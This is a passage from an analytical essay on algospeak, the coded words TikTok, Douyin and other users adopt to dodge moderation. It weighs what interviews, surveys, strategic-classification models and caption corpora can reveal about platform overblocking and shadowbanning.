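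The experiment also covers only one topic in one language, and a researcher wrote the disguises rather than taking them from users. No human readers took part, and a model's failure to restore a disguised word is weak evidence that teenagers who use the word every day would fail too. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both tasks. The results support the general shape of the trade-off, but readers on a real platform could stop understanding at a quite different point.

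### Where the beliefs come from

In iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store*, the researcher Daniel Klug says users experience moderation as arbitrary. TikTok banned some videos but not others that were similar or even identical, so people use algospeak by trial and error.

Someone who always uses code can't easily correct a mistaken belief by trial and error, because she never finds out what would have happened to the plain wording. The creator could learn a lot from 30 plain posts. If the chance of a penalty were 10% per post, she would get through all 30 unpunished only about 4% of the time, compared with 74% if it were 1%. But she currently expects each plain post to cost her $10 more than a coded one, or $300 in total, and she may not want to spend that much to find out. Her results would also be unreliable if the platform demoted posts without telling her.

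Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for problems in which people change their behaviour to get a better verdict from a classifier. Early models assumed that everyone knew the classifier exactly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) drops that assumption. In its model, users start with the same beliefs about which classifier the institution might be using. The institution may truthfully release some information about the classifier, and users then act on their updated beliefs.

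*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that small errors of belief can have large effects in lending. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 700, but applicants have worked out from their friends' results that the cutoff is 690. They are wrong only about people who score between 690 and 699. But everyone who could have raised their score to 700 now stops at 690, because further improvement seems a waste of effort, and the bank rejects them all, including some who would have repaid the loan. In experiments on loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy made the classifier more accurate, so openness isn't always better for the institution.

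The same thing could happen to someone who changes one letter of a word because her friends say that is enough, when the filter can still detect the word. She goes to the trouble of disguising it and is penalized anyway. She is also worse off than the loan applicant, who at least learns that the bank has turned him down.

### Mistakes that users prevent

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) presents the model of this kind that bears most directly on false positives. It defines "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve a favourable verdict must incur to get one. Creditworthy Americans, for example, open credit lines they don't need in order to improve their scores. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about costs, making a classifier more accurate by hardening it against gaming also increases the social burden. This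 burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

The theorem doesn't transfer exactly to algospeak. It assumes that applicants must spend more the further they move towards looking deserving, whereas respelling a word doesn't change whether the post deserves to stay up. But social burden is still a useful idea because it counts a harm that precision figures leave out. Suppose 1,000 people want to post permitted videos about suicide, and the filter would wrongly penalise 100 of them, costing them $200 each, or $20,000 in total. If those 100 knew who they were, they could avoid the penalty by spending $10 each on coded language, or $1,000 in total. Because they don't know, all 1,000 use it and spend $10,000. If it works, the platform's records contain no false positives on the topic, even though the filter hasn't improved and users are spending money to avoid it.

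*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models moderation itself but is less helpful here. In the model, users change their posts to fit a harmful trend and gain attention, and the platform tries to limit this distortion without filtering out too much speech. The model has no correct labels, so it has no false positives. It also counts a user's changes as distortion only if the filter would have allowed the original post, and otherwise treats them as beneficial compliance. It would therefore count no distortion when a user writes "unalived" because the filter would wrongly block "killed himself".

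### Heavy algospeak as a diagnostic test

An investigator can usually see the code words but not the calculations that led users to choose them. She can treat heavy algospeak on a topic much as a doctor treats a positive test result, by comparing how often it appears when moderation overreaches with how often it appears when moderation doesn't.

Call a topic overblocked if the platform acts against many posts on it that it has no good reason to act against. Suppose that 20 topics in every 100 are overblocked, and that heavy code appears on 80% of those and on 40% of the others. Heavy code then appears on 16 of the 20 overblocked topics and 32 of the remaining 80. Of the 48 topics with heavy code, 16 are overblocked, which is one third. In general, if a share *s* of topics are overblocked, and heavy code appears on a share *h* of those and a share *a* of the rest,

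chance of overblocking given heavy code = *sh* / (*sh* + (1 − *s*)*a*).

The arithmetic is the same as for a classifier's precision. Heavy use of coded language raises the probability of overblocking from 20% to 33%, so it is some evidence of overblocking, but two out of three accusations based on it would be false.

Now suppose the investigator makes extra checks that remove most of the false alarms, so that only 10% of the topics that are not overblocked still count as heavily coded. That leaves 8 false alarms out of 80 topics. If the checks wrongly discard none of the 16 true cases, 16 out of 24 are overblocked, or two thirds. Real checks would probably discard some true cases too. The test can withstand this fairly well, but it fails if people respond to overblocking by going silent:

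| Situation | Overblocked topics with heavy code (of 20) | Other topics with heavy code (of 80) | Chance of overblocking given heavy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Checks remove false alarms only | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Checks also discard a quarter of true cases | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| No checks, and silence replaces code on half the true cases | 8 | 32 | 20% |

In the last row, heavy code is equally common on both kinds of topic, so finding it leaves the chance of overblocking at the original 20%. All these rates are invented. To use the formula, an investigator would have to estimate them from cases where she already knew from other evidence whether the topic was overblocked.

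### What causes false alarms

Rumour raises *b* above the true chance of a penalty, as it does for the creator who believes the chance is 10% when it is actually 1%. Researchers can check for this by comparing what happens to plain and coded versions of the same post.

Copying can produce algospeak even when *b* is zero. Penney considers fear of punishment a narrow and empirically weak explanation of chilling effects, and proposes that people who are unsure how to act mostly conform to what they take to be the social norm. On this account, chilling effects shape what people say as well as silencing them. If everyone on TikTok seems to write "unalive", a newcomer may feel awkward writing anything else. For her, *C* is negative, because the plain word is more embarrassing than the coded one. Copying probably explains the museum label about Cobain, since museum labels don't go through automated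 moderation. Investigators can look for algospeak in other places without automated moderation.

Creators who post one video to several platforms have reason to word it for the strictest one. If one platform penalises "suicide" and two others ignore it, recording a second version for the tolerant platforms may take more work than saying "unalive" on all three. An investigator would then find frequent coded language on two platforms whose rules did not cause it. Comparing these creators with people who post on only one platform would help reveal this.

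Evasion by people who conceal harm is a different kind of false alarm, because their beliefs about moderation may be accurate. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, study "toxic algospeak", coded language that conveys harm while evading detection, using 13,780 highly evasive posts from 721,236 in Reddit discussions of climate. If that label is right, these posts are evidence of false negatives rather than overblocking. Someone has to read a sample of the coded posts and judge whether the rules permit them and whether the rules should.

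### What the test misses

The creator's original calculation left out the option of saying nothing. Suppose that discussing her brother's suicide is worth $15 to her before subtracting any penalty or the cost of using code. With the original figures, plain speech is worth $15 − $20 = −$5, code is worth $15 − $10 = $5, and silence is worth nothing, so she uses code. Now suppose the platform threatens to close her account, which would cost her $2,000, and its software detects the code 2% of the time. Plain speech is then worth $15 − $200 = −$185 and code is worth $15 − $10 − $40 = −$35, so she stays silent, and the harsher penalty has reduced the amount of algospeak.

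Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, reach a starker version of this result. In their model, an authority, which may be a government or a platform, decides how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. Each person then weighs the wish to speak against the expected punishment. They prove that for any population, some policy produces complete self-censorship. Under that policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, observes everything and credibly threatens a punishment severe enough to deter even the boldest person. Nobody dissents, so the authority never punishes anyone, and an investigator who counted penalties, complaints or code words would find none.

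Less extreme policies can also mislead an observer. Daymude and colleagues find that if penalties increase with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, people with moderate disagreements may say what they think while those with the strongest disagreements tone theirs down, so the visible disagreement is milder than the real one. Their account of how individuals choose also holds when people have only noisy estimates of the authority's policy, so uncertainty about the rules doesn't prevent self-censorship.

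People in this model choose how much to say but can't disguise it with code words. In practice, a disguise helps only if it makes detection less likely, and on some topics the remaining risk may be too great. Daymude and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from politically sensitive topics after a new national security law. None of these responses leaves a code word behind, and users who abandon a platform altogether leave no account to study.

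Users may also fail to notice overreach. If a platform secretly demotes 10% of innocent posts on a topic, but users think it demotes only 1%, most will keep writing plainly and blame their videos for the poor results.

The absence of algospeak therefore can't show that a system isn't overblocking. In the diagnostic example without checks, 52 topics lack heavy code and 4 of them (about 8%) are overblocked, so the absence of code is mildly reassuring. If people go silent instead of using code on half of the overblocked topics that had heavy code, 12 of the 60 topics without heavy code (20%) are overblocked, and its absence is no longer reassuring. Detecting this silence requires a record of what people did before. Wikipedia's traffic data provided such a record in June 2013, when reports of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency became widely known. Visits to articles on privacy-sensitive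 subjects fell immediately. A count of coded words could not have detected the change, because people were only reading.

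## Interviews and surveys: why people say they use coded words

In June and July 2022, shortly after the word "algospeak" became widely known, Daniel Klug, Ella Steen and Kathryn Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used coded words. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published a study of algospeak before. The creators mostly said that TikTok kept penalising them for harmless videos and that coded wording helped.

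### Choosing the interviewees

The researchers compiled 70 coded terms from news articles and from posts on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. They searched TikTok for each term and chose up to ten videos that used it as code. They skipped videos that used a term literally, such as one about actual cornucopias ("cornucopia" is code for "homophobia"). To protect themselves and their interviewees, they also skipped videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, including one that used a snowflake emoji to mean cocaine. They wrote to 198 creators through Instagram, because TikTok restricts messages between strangers, and 19 gave interviews averaging half an hour.

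The exclusions were sensible precautions, but they partly determined the result. Drug dealers and extremists who wrote in code could hardly have been in the sample, and they would have had little reason to explain their motives to a university researcher. The study therefore can't show that harmful motives are rare.

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, acknowledge that their sample was also biased by country, gender, age and ethnicity. Of the 19 interviewees, 15 lived in the United States, 16 were white, and none was older than 32. The size of their audiences may matter more. All had at least 14,000 followers and one had 554,000, so many had a lot to lose from a penalty and would have found code worthwhile even if the risk of one was low. The researchers found every interviewee through a code word, so they could not meet anyone who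 had dropped a subject altogether or who had always written "suicide" plainly without any trouble.

Four of the 19 were included in the sample because they used a disguised form of "link in bio", such as "blink in lio". Creators use the phrase to send viewers to a web page outside the app, and those who disguise it presumably fear that TikTok demotes such posts. If so, they are evading a commercial restriction, which may be unfair but has little to do with taboo subjects.

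The interviewers avoided leading questions. They asked what influenced the decision to use algospeak, and followed up on moderation if the interviewee brought it up.

### Four complaints

The researchers sorted the creators' complaints about TikTok's automated moderation into four kinds: that it ignored context, acted at random, was inaccurate, and was biased against marginalised groups.

The complaints about context are the most specific. One creator blamed TikTok's removal of an educational video about sexual assault on the written word "harassment", and found that videos stayed up if the word was partly masked. This is close to an experiment, since the same person covered the same subject and changed one word, though a few videos can't rule out coincidence. Another creator, who comments on race, had become so wary that they felt the need to disguise the word "white" even in a sentence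 about a favourite colour.

Other removals made no sense to the people affected. One creator lost a video with a joke about flicking the Chicago Bean, a large public sculpture. Another received a child-safety violation for a video that showed no children or bare skin. If moderation were random, respelling words would not help, but people might keep doing it because some respelled posts would stay up by chance. Kasprzak (2026), in *Algospeak, czyli jak uniknąć bana w social mediach* ("Algospeak, or how to avoid a social media ban"), reports that Polish creators have reacted to erratic losses of reach by using more coded words, such as "@b0rc!@" for *aborcja* (abortion).

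The complaints about inaccuracy usually involved a comparison. A sex educator had a diagram of a vulva removed but kept seeing hate speech and explicit videos. TikTok took down a pole dancer's video, filmed in a T-shirt and shorts, while videos of women in tiny bikinis stayed up. These comparisons are less fair than they look, because creators know about every video of their own that TikTok removes but mostly see other people's videos only if TikTok has left them up. So moderation will look more lenient towards others than it is.

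The creators who complained of bias had the most serious grievance. Some said that TikTok removed or hid videos merely because they contained the word "lesbian". One kept reposting a video about LGBTQ+ issues and said that TikTok shadowbanned it ten times before it reached the main feed, by which time it contained a lot of algospeak. The algospeak may have gotten the video past persistent suppression, or the eleventh attempt may have succeeded by chance. A classifier can be both biased and random if its mistakes are unpredictable for any one video but more frequent for some groups.

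All 19 creators reported far fewer problems when they used coded words, and one called the practice 90% effective. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because people tend to change their wording just after a run of removals, when removals would probably have become less frequent anyway.

### Notices and disputed rules

Some creators knew, rather than guessed, that TikTok had acted against them, and roughly why. Klug and colleagues report that most of their interviewees had received violation notices from TikTok, for offences such as harassment, dangerous acts and adult nudity. TikTok had removed videos, blocked people from uploading and in some cases banned accounts. It remains uncertain whether TikTok was wrong to do so.

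The researchers call all of these violations unjust because the content was "benign". However, they note that some of the interviewees' videos were not safe for work, though their makers felt they were valuable to a particular audience. If a video broke a rule against sexual content, TikTok enforced its rule correctly even if the video was valuable, and the complaint should be that the rule is overbroad. One queer creator used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed, friendly sense, and said that TikTok always removed it as hate speech. The creator switched to the letter "f" followed by a baguette emoji. Those removals were false positives only if TikTok's rules allowed reclaimed slurs, which we can't learn from an interview about motives.

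The researchers also searched TikTok for some coded words themselves, rather than relying on anyone's memory. Searches for "ouid" (weed), "sewer slide" (suicide) and "kermit sewer slide" (commit suicide) returned no videos, only reminders of TikTok's guidelines or a crisis helpline. TikTok evidently recognized these codes and was restricting them, at least in search.

### What coded wording costs

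Coded language protected the creators' videos but often made them worse. One interviewee in Klug and colleagues' study called it a "double-edged sword", and a sex educator complained of putting more effort into dodging the moderation bot than into being helpful. As creators came to believe that TikTok was learning their spellings, some turned to stranger workarounds. One whispered "vulva", and another advised viewers to "use these rubber bands on your eggplant". Five of the 19 said their audiences found the code funny, and one of them, a comedian, used it partly for that reason but also found it frustrating.

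In Pase's *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, the sex educator Evie Plumb says that disguised words can also shut out people with learning disabilities. She had switched to "seggs" after TikTok flagged many of her videos, but eventually lost her account anyway.

News organisations face the same trade-off. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, publishes in 32 languages, and its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, told Pase that TikTok flags some of its videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team therefore puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. It avoids euphemisms such as "corn" for "porn" because they are specific to particular languages and groups, and other people may misunderstand them. Several of the TikTok creators had instead concluded that new words like "unalive" evade moderation better than respellings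 do. Both could be right, since Deutsche Welle chooses respellings because strangers can understand them more easily, even if filters can also detect them more easily.

Marzano insists that Deutsche Welle is "not self-censoring", because the topics it leaves off TikTok appear on its website, podcast and other channels. This is a fair defence of the organisation as a whole, but people who get their news only from TikTok won't see those topics.

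*Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (Williams, 2023) describes other responses to suspected suppression. Williams examined the TikTok accounts of ten Black women and one Black non-binary person in October and November 2023. When their view counts collapsed, some of them blamed a "TikTok glitch" rather than a "shadowban", which avoided faulting either themselves or the company. They reassured one another, followed popular trends and added hashtags such as #BlackGirlTikTok to find their audience. Commenters suggested holding videos back until the glitch had passed. Adding a hashtag is almost the opposite of using coded words, because it makes a video's subject clearer to the system. Williams found some of her material by searching for #TikTokGlitch, so the study can't show how common the experience is, and the sample is too small to distinguish suppression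 from an ordinary loss of popularity.

Some people also adjust what they say because of their audience. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. People with larger audiences posted less, felt less supported and were less likely to express their opinions. Those who did speak often shifted their stated views towards what they took to be the group's norm. The study covered opinions rather than code words, but the same motive could lead a creator to write "unalived" to spare her followers' feelings, and an interviewer who asked only about algorithms might not learn this.

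### How many people believe platforms hide their posts

A sample of nineteen creators can't show how common such experiences are. The usual baseline is a November 2021 national survey of American social media users by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group. Gabriel Nicholas, who conducted the research, writes in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* that nearly one in ten believed a platform had shadowbanned them. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* gives the exact figure as 9.2% over the previous year. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook, 4.1% for Twitter, 3.8% for Instagram and 3.2% for TikTok. TikTok's low figure is surprising because it is the platform most associated with algospeak, though the survey took place before the word became widely known.

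Rekdal, in *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*, reports a larger figure: 274 of the 1,205 people surveyed (23%) believed they had been shadowbanned. This overstates how common the belief was, because the survey had a quota of 300 people who believed this, so that there would be enough of them to question in detail, according to the questionnaire published by CDT (2022).

CDT grouped people who had "known" that a platform was secretly blocking their posts with those who had only "suspected" it. It also asked these people what had first made them realise or suspect it, allowing up to two answers. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) report in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that the most common sign was a drop in engagement, such as likes and comments (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%).

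A drop in engagement is poor evidence of a shadowban, because posts do badly for many other reasons. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a platform shadowbans 10 of every 1,000 videos and all 10 do badly, but so do 20% of the other 990. Shadowbans would then account for only 10 of the 208 videos that did badly, so creators who blamed a shadowban every time would be right about 5% of the time.

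The second-account check is better, but it detects only complete blocks. If a post is missing when its author opens her profile from a friend's phone, something is probably blocking it. A demoted post still appears on the profile, so the check can't rule out demotion.

People who believed they had been shadowbanned were also quite unlike the sex educators and queer creators in the interviews. Thakur, CDT's research director, reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that they were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often attributed the shadowbans to their political views (39%) and their positions on social issues (29%). Conservatives and transgender people both believe that the same companies shadowban them, but this may be true of only one group, and how strongly people believe it doesn't show which.

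For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) ran a more detailed survey of British TikTok users who had posted at least once. They recruited 827 people, including extra LGBTQ+ respondents, and kept the 627 who passed all three attention checks. Marginalised users often felt that TikTok was censoring content that broke none of its guidelines. The researchers asked about both removal and suppression, and told respondents that very few views might indicate suppression, so some people may have counted unpopular videos as censored. They also caution that the word "censorship" may have influenced the answers.

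Their questions are nevertheless unusually useful for separating the senses of overreach. For each of 13 topics, from swearing to minority experience, they asked whether TikTok's algorithm censored some posts about it and whether the guidelines forbade it. A respondent who answers yes and then no claims that TikTok censors posts its rules allow. Respondents also rated possible reasons for this gap. Some reasons, such as a bad algorithm or a one-time mistake, describe miscalibration, while others, such as stricter unpublished guidelines, describe illegitimacy.

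Ungless and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, in which Black and transgender users reported losing posts about their own experiences that followed site policy. Conservative users also reported many removals, but typically for hate speech or misinformation that broke the rules. The content of the removed posts matters because both groups might feel equally persecuted, but only the first describes false positives. This contrast still depends on people's own accounts of their posts.

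### Folk theories and denials

Ungless and colleagues describe the Identity Strainer Theory, a folk theory that TikTok suppresses posts according to the creator's race, body size, disability, sexuality or other social identity. Laura Savolainen calls the belief in shadowbanning "algorithmic folklore". Ibrahim and Girmay write that platforms deny such theories and users can't easily disprove them. They add that interview studies, including one led by Dan Delmonaco, found users treating a gap in views between similar posts as definitive proof of suppression. Ibrahim and Girmay's own audit shows how such comparisons can mislead when the accounts differ in size and language.

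The habit is older than TikTok. Sarah Myers West, who surveyed users about moderation in the run-up to the 2016 US election, told Rekdal that some people counted an unexplained loss of followers as moderation. Others assumed hostile users were reporting them, and some didn't understand what had happened and wanted to know how to avoid it in future.

Users have some reason for these suspicions, because platforms do demote posts without telling the people who posted them. Gillespie (2022) notes in *Do Not Recommend* that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged reducing the spread of what they call "borderline content". Some specific suspicions have also proved right, as when leaked documents showed that TikTok had told moderators to limit the reach of disabled people's videos.

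Companies have nevertheless denied shadowbanning in sweeping terms. Twitter once said, "Simply put, we don't shadow ban! Ever," but it also said that it ranked posts by "bad-faith actors" lower. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2022 that Facebook had no shadowbanning policy, but acknowledged that people probably used the word for its demotions. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, calls such denials a "semantical sleight-of-hand" because a company can reject the word while continuing the practice.

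The communication researcher Kelley Cotter uses a stronger term, "black box gaslighting", and argues that platforms exploit their position as the only authority on their own algorithms to make users doubt what they have correctly observed. Many of CDT's respondents felt this way about the companies' public denials. The charge is convincing when a company denies something it does, but less so when it tells a particular creator that it didn't demote her video, since that may well be true. Companies may have good reason to hide moderation from some users, such as spammers, but they don't need to deny that hidden moderation exists.

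Users are right that platforms secretly demote some posts, but the belief that TikTok demoted a particular video because it contained the word "suicide" needs separate evidence. Denials that confuse the two make the dispute worse, because a user who learns that a company wrongly denied secretly demoting any posts has less reason to trust what it says about a particular video.

Platforms could let users check whether their posts have been limited, and some have begun to. In August 2026 X began testing a settings page for this. But Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) ("X's shadowbans become more visible without really becoming clearer") found that the page mostly supplies aggregate statistics in raw data files. Few people will correct a folk theory by reading such files.

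The BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) points out that people act on what they believe about algorithms, right or wrong, and that their behaviour then shapes the algorithms. If bereaved families and charities all stopped writing "suicide", a larger share of the posts that still contained the word would be harmful, and a classifier trained on them could learn to treat the word as more suspicious. A false rumour that TikTok penalises the word could then become partly true.

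*We are going to kill “unalive”* (Dash, 2026) suggests that people may say "unalive" only because nobody is willing to find out what happens if they use plain words. Some of the 19 interviewed creators also had doubts. Three thought that others might be mistaking ordinary low view counts for shadowbans, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

A creator is still the best source on why she typed "seggs", how much work it took and what notices TikTok sent her. But she can't know what would have happened to the same video if she had posted it at the same moment with the word "sex". Interviewing a thousand creators instead of 19 would give a much better estimate of how many share her belief, but it would not provide that comparison.

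## Large text collections: what is altered and by whom

Researchers who collect posts in bulk can study people who would never agree to an interview. They can also count how often the same people leave a word unaltered, which few creators could recall accurately. But they don't have the writer's explanation, so they have to infer the motive from patterns in the text.

### Chinese film recaps

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, taken from 96 YouTube channels. Of these channels, 73 also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had a much larger following. Film recaps often mention murders, guns and ghosts, so Zhao expected more algospeak in them than in videos about pets. Many of the films are also unlicensed in mainland China, which may make the people who retell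 them unusually nervous. A random sample of Chinese videos would probably contain less algospeak.

The creators altered their captions but not the spoken narration. Because the captions are part of the video image, Zhao had to extract them with image-recognition software. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the creator wrote 精灵 ("elf", pronounced *jingling*) as 精L, replacing the second character with the first letter of its pronunciation. Zhao counted only changes like this, where Latin letters replace Chinese characters without any linguistic need. The count leaves out emoji, skipped characters and euphemisms such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so it understates how much the creators disguise.

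To find the altered words, Zhao fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 20 examples and had it pick out suspicious letters and guess the original word. Zhao then checked the guesses by hand, going back to the full caption or the video when more than one reading was possible. The resulting dictionary has 2,067 altered terms, a few of which are still ambiguous ("s人" could mean "kill a person" or "dead person"). Zhao left out doubtful cases, which keeps the dictionary accurate but causes it to miss some real alterations.

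About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered term. Some topics attracted much more alteration than others:

| Topic | Altered uses | Plain uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
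| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.2% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |

Across all 15 topics, creators altered about 90,000 of 3.3 million uses, or 2.7%. They left even the words for killing unaltered more than 94% of the time. These rates are low partly because creators differ. About 30% of the channels altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used, while a fifth altered none. Still, a creator who was certain that Douyin penalised the word "kill" would disguise it every time. Occasional disguise fits a vaguer belief, perhaps that a video is safer with fewer risky words.

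Creators probably alter superlatives because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". A film recap isn't an advertisement, and saying that the killer finally escapes makes no claim about a product. But the Chinese words for "last" (最后) and "ultimately" (最终) both begin with the character for "most" (最), and both are among the 20 words that creators altered most often. The creators seem to fear a filter that matches characters regardless of context, as AOL's did with Scunthorpe, and Zhao's captions show that some act as if Douyin has one. If Douyin had such a filter and applied it to film recaps, it would be badly miscalibrated.

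### Sensitivity checkers and rumours

Chinese creators can run a script through a commercial sensitivity checker, which flags words that might cause trouble and suggests a reason for each. Zhao restored the plain wording of the captions and submitted a 5% sample to two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered, and at least one checker flagged 61 of them (35.7%). Most of the words that the checkers flagged were ones that creators had left unaltered.

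There is little sign that the checkers reflect Douyin's actual rules, so their results don't show that creators disguise two words out of three for no reason. Independent companies sell the checkers to creators, and Zhao points out that such a company may exaggerate the danger of a word to look useful and avoid missing anything. The two tools also disagree more than they would if both accurately reproduced Douyin's rules. Zhao set both to Douyin, and Cizhua classed a third of the altered terms as forbidden on that platform specifically, whereas Check51 put nearly all of them in its general categories. Check51's most common explanation is that a word may violate the advertising law or has appeared in known penalty cases, and that users should judge for themselves.

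For these reasons Zhao treats the checkers as a stand-in for what creators believe, though they match even those beliefs only loosely. If creators had followed the checkers, they would have altered many more of the flagged words and few of the others. Some of the mismatch is technical, because a checker may list "die" but not "died". The rest suggests that creators rely more on their own experience and on one another. The 35.7% therefore measures how far creators' guesses agree with the checkers' guesses, rather than how well either matches Douyin's actual moderation.

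Douyin publishes guidance on wording for people who sell goods on the platform, including warnings about absolute claims and medical language. Its vice president, Liang Li, said that these restrictions do not apply to ordinary users. Creators often write "rice" (*mi*) for "money", but Li said that supposed bans on words like "money" were "just rumors being spread around" by unofficial guides to the platform. Douyin has also claimed that it can recognise altered sensitive words. If all of this is true, disguising a word achieves nothing, because Douyin either permits the word or recognises the disguise.

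Creators have some reason to doubt a company's assurances about its own moderation, especially when they have seen merchants penalised for the same words. Zhao describes a "trust gap" and argues that users' beliefs about moderation matter more to algospeak than what platforms moderate. This is a convincing account of why people alter words. But Zhao had no record of what Douyin did to any of the videos, so the study can't show whether the creators or Li were right.

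Zhao expected people to use more algospeak when they had more to lose, and sponsored videos offer a partial test of this. In 498 of the videos, the narrator broke off to promote a product. After adjusting for caption length, the creator's popularity on Douyin and differences between channels, Zhao found that the alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in sponsored videos. For the 189 terms that creators altered most often, it was 3.11 points lower. One sentence in the paper calls the second result an increase, but the coefficient is negative. A creator's follower count had no detectable effect.

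Zhao compared the sponsored videos with unsponsored ones that the same channels had posted on the same day. Creators altered 1.3% of police words in the sponsored videos and 3.3% in the others, but they altered 3.0% of superlatives in the sponsored videos and 2.2% in the others. The advertising law does apply to sponsored videos, so creators seem to have taken more care where they faced a published rule than where they had only heard a rumour. Zhao has no explanation for the lower rates on other topics in sponsored videos. Perhaps sponsors dislike garbled captions, which would discourage creators from using code. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since there were only 498 sponsored videos from 26 channels.

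Zhao thinks the creators more likely wrote these captions for Douyin than to avoid a YouTube penalty on the word "elf", and then uploaded the same files to YouTube, where the audience is probably Chinese speakers overseas. Zhao could not confirm which platform they had in mind, but if it was Douyin, rumours about a platform in China are changing what people read on an American one.

The dictionary contains almost no forbidden political terms, such as disguised forms of Xi Jinping's name, and nothing clearly related to LGBTQ people. Zhao suggests that creators avoid these subjects because they expect severe censorship. For politics there is a simpler explanation, since someone summarising *The Hobbit* has no reason to mention Xi. This explains the absence of LGBTQ terms less well, because plenty of films have gay characters.

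### Fear and play on TikTok

Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, analysed how TikTok creators alter words and which words they choose. They found the practice most common on words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sex. Hughes and colleagues, whose co-authors include both linguists, summarise the seven strategies that they identified:

- replacing letters with symbols, numbers or emoji ("le$bean")
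- changing a sound ("seggs")
- building a new word from existing parts ("unalive")
- substituting a different word ("accountant" for a sex worker)
- swapping the first sounds of two words ("woke smeed" for "smoke weed")
- respelling a word or abbreviation as something else ("essayed" for "SA'd", meaning sexually assaulted)
- choosing a word with a similar rhythm ("panini" for "pandemic")

Calhoun and Fawcett compare the effect to an avoidance register, a special vocabulary that speakers in some societies must use around certain relatives, such as a mother-in-law. The comparison fits in one respect, because the moderation that TikTok creators are trying to evade is always present. But creators have to guess which words to avoid, whereas people who grow up with an avoidance register learn them.

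Some algospeak is much more inventive than evasion requires. A single asterisk would get "smoke weed" past a simple word list more easily than swapping the sounds. In Yates's (2024) interview *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun names "white", as in white people, as one of the most creatively censored words in the study. Creators have replaced it with emoji of teeth and toilet paper, and with phrases like "blank google doc" and "8.5x11", the size of a sheet of American printer paper. Halliday noticed the same abundance in the slang of thieves and prisoners. PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language?* describes how "panini" led to "panoramic" and eventually "pandemilovato", after the singer Demi Lovato. People who replace words because filters now catch the old ones would also produce many variants, but they would have no particular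 need to make them funny.

Other forms add a meaning that the plain word lacks. Calhoun's examples include "Isnotreal" for "Israel", which signals that the writer is critical of Israel's war in Gaza. A writer who only wanted to avoid a filter could use a neutral substitute. Calhoun and Fawcett conclude that algospeak has spread to posts at little risk of moderation, where people use it to be creative, to comment on society or to show which side they are on.

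Broadcasting has a similar history. American regulators could fine radio and television stations for profanity, so the stations bleeped it. Comedians then began adding bleeps because they were funny. A count of bleeps meant to measure censorship would therefore include those added as jokes.

What algospeak can show about moderation depends heavily on how much of it is play, which can't be judged from the words alone. "Seggs" looks the same whether its author is frightened or joking. Asking people is more useful. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a researcher's blog post, summarises a survey and statistical model of why TikTok users disguise words. The type of content was the main influence, and people commonly altered words in posts of a kind they believed TikTok moderated. For some groups, particularly Black users, algospeak was also an opportunity to be creative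 with language. Play therefore seems to accompany fear of moderation more often than it replaces it. But the survey measured what people believed about moderation, so it has the same limit as Zhao's captions.

Calhoun and Fawcett also claim that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects speech by and about marginalised people. A large portion of their examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. Calhoun told Yates that people from all backgrounds alter words, but that most of those who expressed the greatest fear of suppression were from marginalised groups. She said that no public statistics exist on TikTok's moderation, so the claim depends on creators' accounts and on research into other platforms. A collection of altered words can add only a little support, because Black and queer creators may invent more code for several reasons. TikTok may moderate them more, they may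 expect it to, or they may be drawing on rich traditions of wordplay that their communities had long before TikTok.

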